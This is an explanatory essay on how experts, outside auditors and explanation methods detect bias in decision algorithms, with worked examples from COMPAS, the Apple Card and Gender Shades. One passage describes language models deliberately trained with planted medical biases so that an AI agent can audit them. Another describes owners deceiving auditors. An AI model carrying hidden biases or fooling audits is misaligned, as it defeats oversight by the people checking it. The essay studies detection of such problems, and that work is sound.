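The Dutch interviews suggest that projects often don't use the knowledge they have access to. Dankloff and colleagues spoke to 11 people who worked on public-sector algorithms, mostly for detecting fraud or predicting who would need social support. They concluded that policymakers, civil servants and domain experts were less involved than developers, who ended up making policy decisions they might not have the skills to make. Interviewees mentioned developers 189 times, users 107 times and policymakers 92 times. These counts are a rough guide at best, since even a complaint that users were missing counted as a mention of them.

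One programme manager who was interviewed left error rates and bias to the technical team's judgement. A social policy expert at a municipality felt like "an involved bystander" and found it hard to see what the design would mean in real life. A developer said that the team didn't monitor what municipalities did with the results, and worried that officials would mistake correlation for cause and fail to help people at risk of poverty. So the developers also had knowledge that the experts lacked.

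Eleven interviews in one country can't show how common this is. In 2022, Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan similarly described how AI developers had reduced experts to data collectors.

The available software may be part of the problem. Nakao, Strappelli and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Responsible AI*, reviewed programs for investigating fairness and found that most research had gone into helping data scientists. They held workshops with six loan officers and six data scientists at an Italian bank, and used what they learned to design an interface for both groups. The loan officers knew how lending worked but typically had little formal knowledge of AI or fairness measures. A tool like this could let them look for problems without waiting for a data scientist to ask the right question, although it wouldn't give them the authority to have anything changed.

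Experts can also review only a limited number of terms. The pneumonia model had 56, and a doctor could go through all of them in an afternoon. Caruana and colleagues built a second model that used almost 4,000 facts about each patient to predict who would soon return to hospital. They accept that nobody can examine so many terms carefully and suggest sorting them by importance. Sorting helps experts find an error that affects many patients, but a term that matters only to a small group could end up far down the list.

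### When the experts are wrong

Domain knowledge includes a field's habits, some of which are unfair. *Understanding Artificial Intelligence Ethics and Safety* warns that when developers train a model on prejudiced scores or rankings, those judgements become its "ground truth". The people who made the judgements may be the least likely to notice the prejudice. For example, a loan officer who has turned down applicants from one district for 20 years may find a model that does the same sensible.

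Defenders of domain knowledge can reply that developers need the expert's account of how the records came about, but don't have to adopt her opinion of what is fair. The doctors on the pneumonia project could have been prejudiced and still known that hospitals sent asthma patients to intensive care. This reply works for practices that experts are aware of, but not for habits they haven't noticed. The pneumonia model showed a second jump in risk at about 86, which led Caruana and colleagues to wonder whether doctors treat patients over 85 differently, perhaps without realising it, though they also say the jump may be an accident of the data. Few doctors would have volunteered that they might be treating these patients differently.

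Experts can also explain patterns too readily. Early treatment is a plausible reason why chest pain appears to lower the risk of death, but the survey respondent also had a plausible reason why widows earn more. A developer who accepts every plausible explanation is just trusting the expert instead of the model. An expert's explanation is most useful when it leads to a check. Caruana and colleagues would investigate before removing the chest pain term, for example by finding out whether these patients did get care sooner.

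Experts' judgement can also make a model somewhat less accurate. For the original project, doctors divided age into ten bands they considered medically meaningful, and did the same for other measurements. When Caruana and colleagues trained their new model on these bands instead of the exact values, its AUC fell by about 0.01. A hospital might accept this small loss for a model that doctors find easier to use.

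Radiology provides more awkward evidence, because neural networks can predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks that did this with AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99, including on images from hospitals that had supplied none of the training data. Radiologists widely assume that nobody can tell a patient's race from an X-ray, and that race therefore makes no difference to reading one.

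The researchers then tested the explanations a doctor might suggest. None came close:

| Information used to predict race | AUC |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Diagnoses | up to 0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | up to 0.65 |
| The chest X-ray itself | above 0.95 |

Removing the information about bone density made little difference either. The networks still recognised race after a filter removed so much detail that the radiologists on the team couldn't tell they were looking at an X-ray. In most cases, the networks did almost as well with a ninth of the picture as with the whole. Maps of the regions that most influenced the networks showed no consistent pattern, and the researchers never found out what the networks were using.

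A developer who asked a radiologist whether an X-ray model could treat patients differently by race might well have got a confident but wrong answer. An explanation of the model wouldn't have helped the developer much. Gichoya and colleagues recommend checking how well such models perform for patients of different races, sexes and ages, which is output testing.

The researchers trained the networks to identify race, so the study doesn't show that a network trained to find disease uses race. They mention earlier work in which chest X-ray models wrongly classed Black patients and women as healthy more often than white patients and men. They suspect a connection but did not test for one. Medical knowledge helped the researchers decide which explanations to rule out, but not when there was no longer reason for concern.

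### What affected people know

Professionals see many cases, but usually only the part of each that reaches them. The fruit picker in the Robodebt example knew she had earned nothing for half the year, but the officials who billed her did not. Similarly, patients know how much something hurts. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (2023) mentions a neural network that predicted patients' own experience of pain from knee X-rays, which offered a way to reduce previously unexplained racial disparities in pain. If its developers had trained it to copy doctors' assessments, it would have reproduced the doctors' oversights.

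People affected by a system may also have different ideas about what it should protect. Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026), in *I think this is fair*, asked 26 people without AI expertise to assess the fairness of a credit-rating model. The data included 20 facts about each borrower, of which only age and gender were legally protected. AI experts usually check one or a few protected attributes, often with the same measure for each, and may accept a gap of up to 10 percentage points between groups. The participants wanted to check many facts that the law doesn't protect. They chose different measures for different facts and generally set stricter limits, and some preferred to design their own measures.

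Developers learn more from this exercise about people's values than about facts the experts missed. The participants stood in for credit applicants in general, and no decision about their own credit depended on the exercise. It may also be impossible to meet strict limits on several measures at once, as the formula for error rates shows. Someone then has to decide which limits to relax, and knowing how lending works doesn't entitle a loan officer to decide that for the applicants.

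Citizens had almost no part in such decisions in the Dutch projects, where Dankloff and colleagues found them "structurally absent" at every stage. One product owner said that consultations with a citizens' council usually turned into conflict and that it was hard to get people out of "anger mode". Another interviewee complained that a council that rejected a municipality's model had said no to technology in general instead of asking a targeted question. But whether to build a system at all is also a design question, and people whom a fraud model might wrongly accuse have good reason to raise it before they discuss thresholds.

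## What can outside reviewers detect without seeing inside?

People who think a system has treated them unfairly often depend on an outsider, such as a journalist, researcher or regulator, to investigate. If the system is a black box, the outsider must work from whatever its owner releases or the law makes public. Real reviews suggest that outsiders can often find a gap between groups but may be wrong about its cause. This is a narrower problem than the one supporters of explainability often describe, which is that black boxes stop outsiders from finding unintended bias.

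### Four kinds of access

What a reviewer of the lender could learn depends on what she is allowed to see:

| Access | What she gets | What she can learn | What she still can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published results | Past decisions, and perhaps what happened afterwards | Whether approval or error rates differ between groups | What the model would have done with a different application |
| Queries | The right to submit applications and see the results | Whether changing a particular input changes the decision | Whether inputs she hasn't thought of matter |
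| Data and documents | Training records, the target, the list of inputs, internal tests | Whether the gap comes from the data or the design | How a complex model combines its inputs |
| Internals | The model's parameters and intermediate calculations | Whether the decision depends on something the model has inferred, such as gender | How staff use the results, or where the records came from |

Reviewers can gain these kinds of access in a different order. Some companies publish the parameters of their language models but not the training data, so anyone can inspect the internals without knowing what the models learned from. Obermeyer and colleagues, by contrast, explained the bias in the hospital tool using patients' records and the tool's target, without its formula.

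### What ProPublica could see of COMPAS

ProPublica's *Machine Bias* is the best-known review based on published results. This 2016 investigation examined COMPAS, a tool US courts use to predict rearrest. COMPAS's maker, Northpointe, told the reporters that the formula included factors such as education and employment, but it kept the calculations secret.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method. Florida's strong open-records laws allowed the reporters to get the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in Broward County in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 who were assessed before trial and used names and dates of birth to match them with court and jail records. They checked a random sample of 400 cases and found errors in 3.75%.

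COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10. The reporters counted anyone who scored 5 or more as "higher risk" and looked at who was arrested for a new crime within two years:

| Measure | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rated higher risk, among those not rearrested | 805/1,795 = 45% | 349/1,488 = 23% |
| Rated low risk, among those rearrested | 532/1,901 = 28% | 461/966 = 48% |
| Rearrested, among those rated higher risk | 1,369/2,174 = 63% | 505/854 = 59% |

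Both kinds of error favoured white defendants. The reporters then compared scores by race using regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. After they allowed for age, sex, earlier crimes and later arrests, Black defendants were still 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score. They were 77% more likely to get a higher score on a separate measure that predicts violent crime.

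Northpointe rejected the charge of bias and used a different definition of fairness, under which a given score should indicate the same chance of rearrest whatever the defendant's race (Issues in Science and Technology, *What is “Fair”?*). The last row of the table suggests that COMPAS roughly met this definition. It could not have met both definitions, because the two groups were rearrested at different rates. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, argued that ProPublica had used faulty statistics and had not shown that COMPAS itself was biased.

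Because ProPublica published its data, others could check it. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found an important mistake. The reporters had meant to drop everyone they could not follow for two years, but they kept those who had been rearrested. This inflated the rearrest rates, including those in the last row of the table, but had little effect on the error rates in the first two rows. ProPublica's main finding, the gap in error rates, therefore still held.

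### How age could look like race

ProPublica's claim about the effect of race was less well supported, because it depended on guesses about a secret formula. In their regression, the reporters divided defendants into three age bands (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45), which trethe a 26-year-old and a 44-year-old as the same age. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, argue that COMPAS treats those ages differently, and that ProPublica may have mistaken an effect of age for an effect of race.

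To estimate the effect of age, Rudin and colleagues started from Northpointe's description of the formula, in which COMPAS adds up weighted figures for a defendant's age, age at first arrest, criminal history and questionnaire answers. Only the two ages can lower the score, so someone who has just been arrested for the first time and has no other risk factors should have the lowest possible score for their age. The researchers plotted everyone's raw score against their age and traced the bottom edge of the plot, which should show the effect of age alone.

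This edge was a curve, but it would have been a straight line if the formula worked as Northpointe described. The general score fell by about 0.056 points for each year of age up to 33, but by only 0.021 points a year after 50. The violence score fell fastest among the youngest defendants, by about 0.2 points a year up to age 22.

Suppose, for example, that all the Black defendants in the middle age band are 30, all the white defendants are 38, and they are otherwise identical. On Rudin and colleagues' curve, age contributes −1.86 to the general score of a 30-year-old and −2.22 to that of a 38-year-old. The Black defendants would score about 0.35 points higher because they are younger. A reviewer whose regression treated both groups as the same age would wrongly attribute the difference to race.

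Rudin and colleagues then subtracted the estimated effect of age from each score and tried to predict the remainder from criminal history, with and without race. They used four methods for each of the two scores. Adding race reduced the prediction error every time, but only by about 2% to 3%. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are taken into account.

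This is good evidence against ProPublica's regression, but it doesn't show that COMPAS is fair. The researchers had none of the questionnaire answers about work, education or drug use. These answers may matter a lot, because criminal history explained surprisingly little of the score once the researchers had removed the effect of age. One question is about how hard a person finds it to get a job that pays more than the minimum wage. A formula that relied on this answer could penalise people for being poor even if its scores were only weakly related to race. Rudin and colleagues also acknowledge that only COMPAS's designers can verify their reconstruction.

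Outsiders even disagreed about how many facts the formula used. Researchers often said 137, the number of items on the questionnaire. The *Official Response to Science Advances* from equivant, formerly Northpointe, says that most of these items are not used to predict risk. The breakdown that Rudin and colleagues took from the documentation supports this claim, linking 26 items to each of the two scores, in addition to the two ages.

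Secrecy also made it hard to investigate individual scores. Rudin and colleagues found a person with 22 arrests and 40 charges, including robbery with a deadly weapon, who had the lowest possible score for violence. They could not tell whether staff had entered the wrong history or the formula had given that history little weight, or even whether the score was a mistake. Northpointe's representatives were among those who commented on the study, and the researchers replied in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, but outsiders still could not check either side's account without the formula.

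The gap in error rates still remains. Rudin and colleagues found that a model using only age was as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure. A reviewer who saw only the error rates could not have told whether the formula used race, used proxies for it, or simply gave younger people higher scores.

### The Apple Card complaints

The Apple Card case began with even less evidence. In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that his credit limit on the card was 20 times his wife's. He said they filed joint tax returns and she had the better credit score. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak reported a similar difference between his limit and his wife's. Hansson also said staff could not explain the decision and blamed the algorithm.

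These comparisons only resembled paired tests, because spouses can share a home and an income and still have different debts, cards and payment histories. The public had no way to run a real paired test.

The New York State Department of Financial Services could demand much more. Its investigators obtained documents from Apple and from Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card, interviewed people who had complained, and analysed data on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state. In its 2021 report, the department said it had found no unlawful discrimination against women. Men and women with similar credit characteristics generally got similar results, and the bank could identify the factors behind the decisions that people had complained about. However, the department criticised the bank's customer service and lack of transparency.

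This is much better evidence than a handful of couples, but comparing people with similar credit characteristics leaves out any disparity that comes from those characteristics, as Gillis and Spiess warn. Women could still have received lower limits on average if they had shorter credit histories, for example. The public also had to trust the department's analysis, because the applicants' data were confidential.

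The bank could have answered some of the complaints much earlier by telling people which facts had determined their limits. That might have shown why one spouse's limit was higher than the other's, though it would not have proved that the bank treated women fairly in general.

### When outputs were enough

Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru needed no special access for *Gender Shades* (2018), their audit of commercial programs that classified faces as male or female. They collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, labelled them by gender and skin type, and submitted them to programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++.

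The programs were right for about 88% to 94% of faces overall, but they made far more mistakes on women with darker skin. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini described what happened when they tested the same companies' programs again in August 2018:

| Company | Errors on lighter-skinned men, first test | Errors on darker-skinned women, first test | Errors on darker-skinned women, second test |
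|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 0.8% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 0.3% | 34.7% | 17.0% |

All three companies had released new versions since the first audit. Raji and Buolamwini also tested programs from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, and found error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for darker-skinned women. The comparison suggests, but doesn't prove, that public pressure on the named companies helped. In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would stop offering tools that infer gender from faces.

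The audit worked because anyone could query the programs and the researchers knew the right answer for each photograph. A reviewer of the lender may have neither that access nor known right answers. The researchers also examined skin type and gender together, which revealed a problem that an average for all women would have partly hidden. *Gender Shades* didn't establish why the programs failed. The companies' engineers had to work that out, but they didn't need an outsider's explanation to know there was something to fix.

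### Auditing with fewer queries

Language models are harder to test because people can phrase the same request in many ways. Companies may also charge for each query or limit how many an outsider can make. Two methods published in 2026 are designed to get more information from each query.

Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, measure whether a model ranks cases less accurately for one group than for another. They express this as the difference between the groups' AUCs. Their method works as follows:

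1. The auditor queries the model on a small, varied sample of texts.
2. She trains two smaller models to give roughly the same answers on that sample. She makes one of them as unfair as possible on the remaining texts, and the other as fair as possible or biased the other way.
3. The gaps in these two models give her an upper and a lower estimate for the real one.
4. She finds the texts on which the two models disagree most, queries the real model on those, and repeats the process until the two estimates are close.

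In the first trial, the researchers trained a comment-moderation model to treat some groups unfairly. Their method needed 144 queries on average to estimate the gap to within 0.02, while a conventional sample balanced across groups needed 5,956. In the second trial, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini guessed people's occupations from short biographies, and the method needed 340 queries compared with 1,748 for the balanced sample.

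The method saved much less when a rougher estimate was enough. To get within 0.05 for GPT-4.1-mini, it needed 148 queries instead of 212. Even an error of 0.02 is large compared with the gaps in that trial, which ranged from about 0.02 to 0.045, so an auditor might not be able to tell the smallest from zero. The auditor also needs a large collection of texts with known right answers and known groups for the people involved. And the method replaces some of the cost of queries with the cost of repeatedly training models, which could be a problem for the small organisations it is meant to help.

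*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) considers an owner who wants to keep the model secret and may try to hide its bias. The auditor asks about people from different groups together and learns how the model's treatment of them compares, without seeing each person's decision. She chooses comparisons that rule out as many remaining possibilities as she can. This lets her estimate the difference in approval rates while learning less that would help her copy the model.

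If the owner sometimes lies, the auditor asks about several similar sets of people and takes the most common answer. In one test, the researchers trained a simple model on the COMPAS data and gave the owner a 40% chance of trying to falsify each part of an answer. The auditor's average error rose only from 0.019 to 0.021. Another method, which tried to reconstruct the whole model, had no error when the owner was honest but an error of 0.074 when the owner lied.

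This protection depends on the owner being honest more than half the time. An owner who used one model for customers and showed auditors a fairer one could falsify every answer, and more questions would not help. Ajarra and Basu tested only models that classify people from tabular data, so their results may not apply to language models.

### Looking for gender and race inside a language model

Reviewers can audit a model efficiently and still test for the wrong things. They often test a language model by changing "man" to "woman" in an application and comparing the answers. But the model may infer gender from many other words and respond to those instead. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) examine the model's internals to check for this.

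A language model converts text into lists of numbers, called activations, and changes them at each of its layers. Cyberey and colleagues gave models sentences with masculine, feminine and neutral language and compared the activations. This gave them a steering vector, which is a direction in the activations that represents gender. They then took an applicant's profile that didn't mention gender and changed its activations, h, to:

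h′ = (h − existing gender signal) + λv

Here v is the steering vector and λ sets its strength, from −1 (strongly masculine) to 1 (strongly feminine). If the model doesn't use gender, its answer should stay the same as λ changes. The researchers measured bias as the average change in the answer when λ rises by 1.

They tested four fairly small models on 1,000 profiles of German borrowers and asked whether each person was a bad credit risk. They found two steering vectors for each model, using different collections of text. The table gives the results in percentage points. A negative number means the model was less likely to call women a bad risk.

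| Model | Gender stated in the profile | Strongly gendered first names | Steering, two vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.7 | −4.3 | −5.1 and −4.8 |
| Ministral 8B | −1.2 | −2.9 | −2.4 and −0.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −1.3 | −0.9 | −1.2 and −1.8 |
| Fin-Llama3 8B | 1.1 | −1.8 | −3.7 and −2.2 |

A reviewer who only changed the stated gender would have found almost no bias in Llama. Steering suggested that the model was harsher on men, and a second test without internal access supported this. Adding first names that nearly always belong to one sex raised the gap to 4.3 points. An outsider could therefore have found this bias, but only by thinking to use such names. Steering also changed the influence of other facts, such as credit history, less than the names did.

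With steering, most of the models showed differences of less than 1 percentage point on tasks about university admissions and medical questions, which makes it less likely that the method simply exaggerates bias.

The results for a simulated court are harder to interpret. The models had to convict or acquit a defendant based on one statement, written in either African American or mainstream English. Saul-7B, a model trained on legal texts, convicted speakers of African American English 2.9 percentage points more often. Steering the model towards its representation of Black speakers raised convictions by 19.7 points, but steering with a second vector, made from different texts, raised them by only 4.6. When the prompt stated the speaker's race, the model convicted Black speakers 14.7 points less often than white speakers. The other three models also convicted less often when told that a speaker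 was Black, although steering had the opposite effect.

These tests measure responses to different things: a dialect, a racial label and a pattern in the activations. The steering figures also depend on how the researchers scaled the vector. The tests are good evidence that the models' answers depend on something related to race, but a court can't use them to estimate how many Black defendants a model would wrongly convict. To estimate that, a reviewer would need to test the model on the kind of text the court would give it.

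### When internal access misleads the auditor

Researchers can check whether an audit has found the right bias by planting the bias themselves. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to answer medical questions with one of three biases. Some tended to diagnose women with rheumatoid arthritis, some favoured aggressive treatment for young patients, and some chose low doses for Asian patients.

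An AI agent then investigated 163 of these models. For each model, it saw ten answers, could ask up to 15 questions, and had to describe any bias it found. A second AI system scored each description from 1 to 5 by comparing it with the planted bias. The researchers repeated the investigation with each of three tools that use a model's internals. One steers the model towards honest answers, another lists words related to its intermediate calculations, and the third breaks its activations down into labelled features.

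All three tools helped the agent find the racial bias. In one case, the list of words included "Asians", "dosage" and "smaller", and the agent's score rose from 3.44 to 4.44. On age, internal access tended to make the agent perform worse, and steering lowered its average score by 0.21. In one investigation, steering made a model mention lithium, a drug that the patient was not taking. The agent suspected a bias towards prescribing lithium for bipolar disorder and never asked about age. Its score fell from 3.11 to 1.00.

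Without internal access, the agent did best when the bias was visible in the models' written reasoning. When the models gave a biased answer, race appeared as a stated reason 79% of the time, gender 44% and age only 9%. An outsider who relies on a model's stated reasons may therefore miss biases that don't appear in them.

The three biases affected different medical decisions, and the researchers found that the training method also affected how easy a bias was to find, so these results don't show that race is generally easier to audit than age. Without internal tools, the agent asked an average of only 3.4 of its 15 questions, so a more persistent auditor might have done better. The lithium case shows that internal access can give a reviewer a convincing false lead, so she needs to check what she finds against the model's outputs.

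### What outsiders can and can't conclude

Outsiders can reliably detect a difference in results when they have the data needed to test a system's outputs, as Buolamwini and Gebru did. The companies in *Gender Shades* could not plausibly dismiss the errors by saying that nobody had seen inside their programs. If outsiders can also submit queries, they can show that a particular input affects the results.

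Outside reviewers can suspect bias but not confirm it when they have only a few striking cases, as with the Apple Card, or one person's odd score, or when they can't vary the inputs that might matter. Such evidence justifies an investigation, but reviewers usually need the data and documents to settle the question.

Outside reviewers most easily go wrong when identifying causes. With COMPAS, the main obstacle was secrecy. If its formula is a weighted sum, as Northpointe says, disclosing the weights and inputs would show how it uses age and whether it relies on answers about work or education. Disclosing a language model's parameters would reveal much less. Cyberey and colleagues had every parameter of the models they tested and still got conflicting answers about race.

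## Do explanations show the reasons a model used?

People who ask why a model turned them down usually get a post hoc explanation. It can reveal bias only if it is faithful, meaning that it matches what the model does.

### Explaining one refusal

Suppose the lender's model starts each applicant at 20 points. It takes off 4 for high debts, 2 for a short time in the job, and another 2 for having both. Half of all applicants have high debts, half have a short time in the job, and the two are unrelated, so the average score is 16.5. The lender approves anyone with at least 15 points. One applicant has both problems and scores 12, so the lender refuses the application.

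*Shapley values* divide the 4.5 points between her score and the average among her inputs. The idea comes from game theory, where people use it to share a team's winnings among the players. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, give the formula behind SHAP, the best-known method of this kind:

φ(j) = Σ [ |S|! × (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S and j) − v(S) ]

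- φ(j) is the Shapley value of input j, the number of points it adds or takes away.
- F is the set of all inputs, and |F| is how many there are.
- S is a set of inputs that leaves out j, and |S| is how many it contains. The sum Σ covers every such set, including the empty one.
- v(S) is the average score among applicants who share her values for the inputs in S.
- The exclamation mark means "multiply by every smaller whole number", so 3! = 3 × 2 × 1.

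The last bracket is the change in the average when j joins the inputs in S. The fraction in front is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before j. With two inputs there are only two orders:

| Order | Effect of high debts | Effect of short time in job |
|---|---|---|
| Debts first | 14 − 16.5 = −2.5 | 12 − 14 = −2 |
| Job first | 12 − 15 = −3 | 15 − 16.5 = −1.5 |
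| Average (Shapley value) | −2.75 | −1.75 |

The two values add up to −4.5, as they should. With 20 inputs there are more than a million possible sets, so software usually estimates the values.

*LIME* approximates the model near one applicant. It works as follows:

1. The program makes many slightly altered copies of her application.
2. It runs the model on each copy.
3. It gives more weight to copies that are close to the original.
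4. It fits a simple weighted sum to the results, and the weights in that sum are the explanation.

Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2021), in *What will it take to generate fairness-preserving explanations?*, write this as a search for the simple model g that minimises:

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

Here f is the black box, π defines the neighbourhood around the applicant, L measures how poorly g matches f there, and Ω penalises complexity in g. In the example, LIME would estimate the effect of her debts at between −5 and −6 points and the effect of her job at between −3 and −4, depending on how much more weight the closest copies get.

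LIME and SHAP give different figures for the applicant's high debts, and neither is wrong. SHAP compares her with the average applicant, and half of all applicants also have high debts. LIME estimates how the model's output would change if her debts changed.

A *counterfactual explanation* comes from searching for the smallest change that would reverse the decision. The applicant would score 18 without her high debts and 16 with more time in her job. Either change would get her the loan, so someone has to decide which one counts as smaller.

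None of these methods requires access to the model's inner workings, so they are closer to output testing than the word "explanation" suggests.

### A score that ignores group membership

Now suppose the lender uses a different score, which subtracts 3 points if an applicant's postcode is on a list. The list covers 80% of applicants in group B and 20% in group A. The formula doesn't use group membership, and the groups are alike in every other way. The average deductions are:

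- Group B: 0.80 × 3 = 2.4 points
- Group A: 0.20 × 3 = 0.6 points

Group B therefore scores 1.8 points lower on average. But if the lender adds group membership to the list of inputs and runs LIME, group membership will have zero importance, because changing it never changes the score. A counterfactual explanation will correctly show an applicant from group B that she would have got the same result in group A with the same postcode.

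So low importance for a protected attribute does not show that a model is fair. Dai and colleagues make the same point and add that zero importance "might even be alarming rather than reassuring", because some methods for making models fairer use the protected attribute.

Whether SHAP gives group membership a value of zero depends on how the software calculates v(S). Popular versions ignore correlations between inputs and give it exactly zero. The formula above averages over people who share the same values, so it divides an effect among correlated inputs. If the groups are the same size, it gives group membership −0.45 points for everyone in group B and +0.45 for everyone in group A. That is a useful warning, but the difference of 0.9 is only half of the 1.8-point gap. The lender could also correctly reply that its own formula never uses group membership.

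A careful reader might notice the 3 points for postcode and ask who lives in those districts. Proxies are harder to spot when a model has many weak ones. If 60 inputs each contributed 0.03 points to the gap, the total would still be 1.8 points, but no single input would look important.

Explanation software has not always helped people make this connection. Alikhademi, Drobina and Richardson (2021), in *Can Explainable AI Explain Unfairness?*, checked four explanation tools, including LIME, against a list of features that would help users find bias. None had a feature for examining how attributes that users mark as sensitive affect a model's performance. The researchers recorded only whether each feature existed, not how well it worked, and developers may have added features since.

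### Fair results from unfair reasoning

The postcode score has a harmless-looking explanation and unequal results. Popoola and Sheppard's survey of more than 300 publications is about the opposite problem, in which a model meets every standard test of its outputs but reasons unfairly. They call this procedural bias. On their definition, people who are alike in every relevant respect should be equally likely to get any given explanation, whatever their group:

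P(explanation | relevant facts, group A) = P(explanation | relevant facts, group B)

They imagine two loan applicants who differ only in their group. The lender approves both, but its model penalises one more heavily for debt and rewards the other more generously for income. Some invented numbers show why this could matter. Suppose the model approves anyone with a score above zero:

| | Applicant from group A | Applicant from group B |
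|---|---|---|
| Income | +6 | +5 |
| Debts | −2 | −3 |
| Score | 4 (approved) | 2 (approved) |
| Score if debts were twice as high | 2 (approved) | −1 (refused) |

An output test would expose this bias if it included enough people with high debts. If the lender's past applicants included few such people, the results could look equal until the lender started serving a different market.

To apply the definition, someone has to decide which facts are relevant. If postcode is relevant to repayment, the postcode score passes, because people with the same postcode get the same explanation. If it isn't, the score fails, because 80% of group B and only 20% of group A get an explanation that includes the deduction. The formula doesn't determine whether postcode is relevant, so this test of a model's reasoning also requires domain knowledge.

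Popoola and Sheppard conclude that post hoc methods cannot certify that a model's reasoning is fair, because that would require assumptions about causes that data on inputs and outputs can't supply. This is a strong objection to using an explanation as proof of fairness, but a weaker one to using it as a clue that a reviewer can follow up by other means.

### When nobody suspects the pattern

Supporters of explanation say it can reveal problems a reviewer would not have thought to test for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) checked this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by planting false patterns in images. In a set of hand X-rays, for example, they added a hospital's tag to images of children who had not reached puberty. A model trained to estimate bone age then learned to rely on the tag. They also planted stripes and blurred backgrounds,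 and used knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

They counted a model as faulty if adding the pattern to other images made the model switch to the associated answer more than 85% of the time. They then tried three types of explanation: maps of the pixels that mattered most, scores for how much a model relied on a named concept, and rankings of the training images that most influenced a result.

When the researchers knew what they were looking for and the pattern was easy to see, the methods could usually confirm it. Pixel maps and concept scores struggled with the blurred background even then. When the researchers looked only at images without the pattern, as a person might if they didn't suspect it, the explanations gave no conclusive sign that a model was faulty.

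The pixel maps also produced false alarms. Using photographs of dogs with a tag added, the researchers scored each map's similarity to one that highlighted only the tag, with 1 meaning identical. One method's maps scored 0.71 for a model that relied on the tag and 0.76 for a model that ignored it. A reviewer who trusted these maps could have concluded that the wrong model relied on the tag.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a model that identified dog breeds. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Among people not warned about false patterns, the median rating for a faulty model was 3 with each type of explanation and 4 with no explanation. The explanations seem to have made people a little warier, but not enough to reject the model. Among those who were warned, only the people who saw concept scores rejected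 the faulty model, with a median rating of 2.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) builds on this work but is more hopeful, proposing that some post hoc explanations may reveal unsuspected patterns. Loan data should also be easier to check than images, because a reviewer can read "postcode" in a list, while a blurred background in an image has no label. But the data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study also had labelled inputs, and on average they noticed fewer than half of the problems.

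### Explanations that fit some groups worse

An explanation can be accurate for most people and wrong for a minority. Dai and colleagues give the example of a model that approves people from one group if they score above 6 and people from another if they score above 5, perhaps because engineers adjusted it to be fairer. If the groups are the same size, an explanation method that fits a single simple rule will put the cutoff at about 5.5, which is wrong for both. When the researchers made the first group only 27% of the population, LIME put the cutoff much closer to 5, which was nearly right for the majority but badly wrong for the minority.

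Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, looked for this problem in real data by measuring fidelity, which is how closely the simple model in an explanation reproduces the black-box model's decisions. Average fidelity can be high even when fidelity for one group is low. Suppose an explanation agrees with a lender's model for 873 of 900 applicants in group A (97%) and 77 of 100 in group B (77%). The explanation has an overall fidelity of 95%, but gets the model's decision wrong for nearly a quarter of group B.

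The researchers tested four explanation methods on two types of black-box model, using data on incomes, law students' bar exam results, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. Fidelity differed between groups by up to 7%. For disadvantaged groups, it was as much as 21% below the overall average.

They also proved that these errors can distort the apparent fairness of a model. If an explanation imitates the black box's decisions, then:

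gap in the explanation − gap in the black box = average error for group A − average error for group B

The lender's original model approved 60% of group A and 30% of group B, so the gap between their approval rates was 30 points. Suppose an explanation of the model approves 58% of group A and 38% of group B. Its rate is 2 points too low for group A and 8 points too high for group B, so a reviewer who relied on it would think the gap was 20 points instead of 30.

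Balagopalan and colleagues gave small groups more weight when they trained the explanations, which reduced the differences in fidelity but didn't eliminate them. Dai and colleagues changed LIME so that it was also optimized to preserve the gap in approval rates, and got promising results on the COMPAS data. Both remedies require data on people's groups, which lenders may not have.

These errors happen even when everyone is honest. A model's owner can also deliberately supply an explanation that makes the model look fairer than it is.

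### Rudin's answer

Rudin thinks people should stop trying to explain black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. If an explanation matched a black box in every case, people could use the explanation and throw away the black box. An explanation that doesn't match in every case must be wrong about the model for somebody. Balagopalan and colleagues extend this argument by showing that explanations can be wrong more often for some groups than for others.

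Rudin argues that interpretable models are often as accurate as other models, or nearly so, when the inputs are meaningful facts, such as age or number of past crimes. This is a reply to the usual objection that interpretable models are less accurate. Many models can fit the same data about equally well, so there is a good chance one of them is simple.

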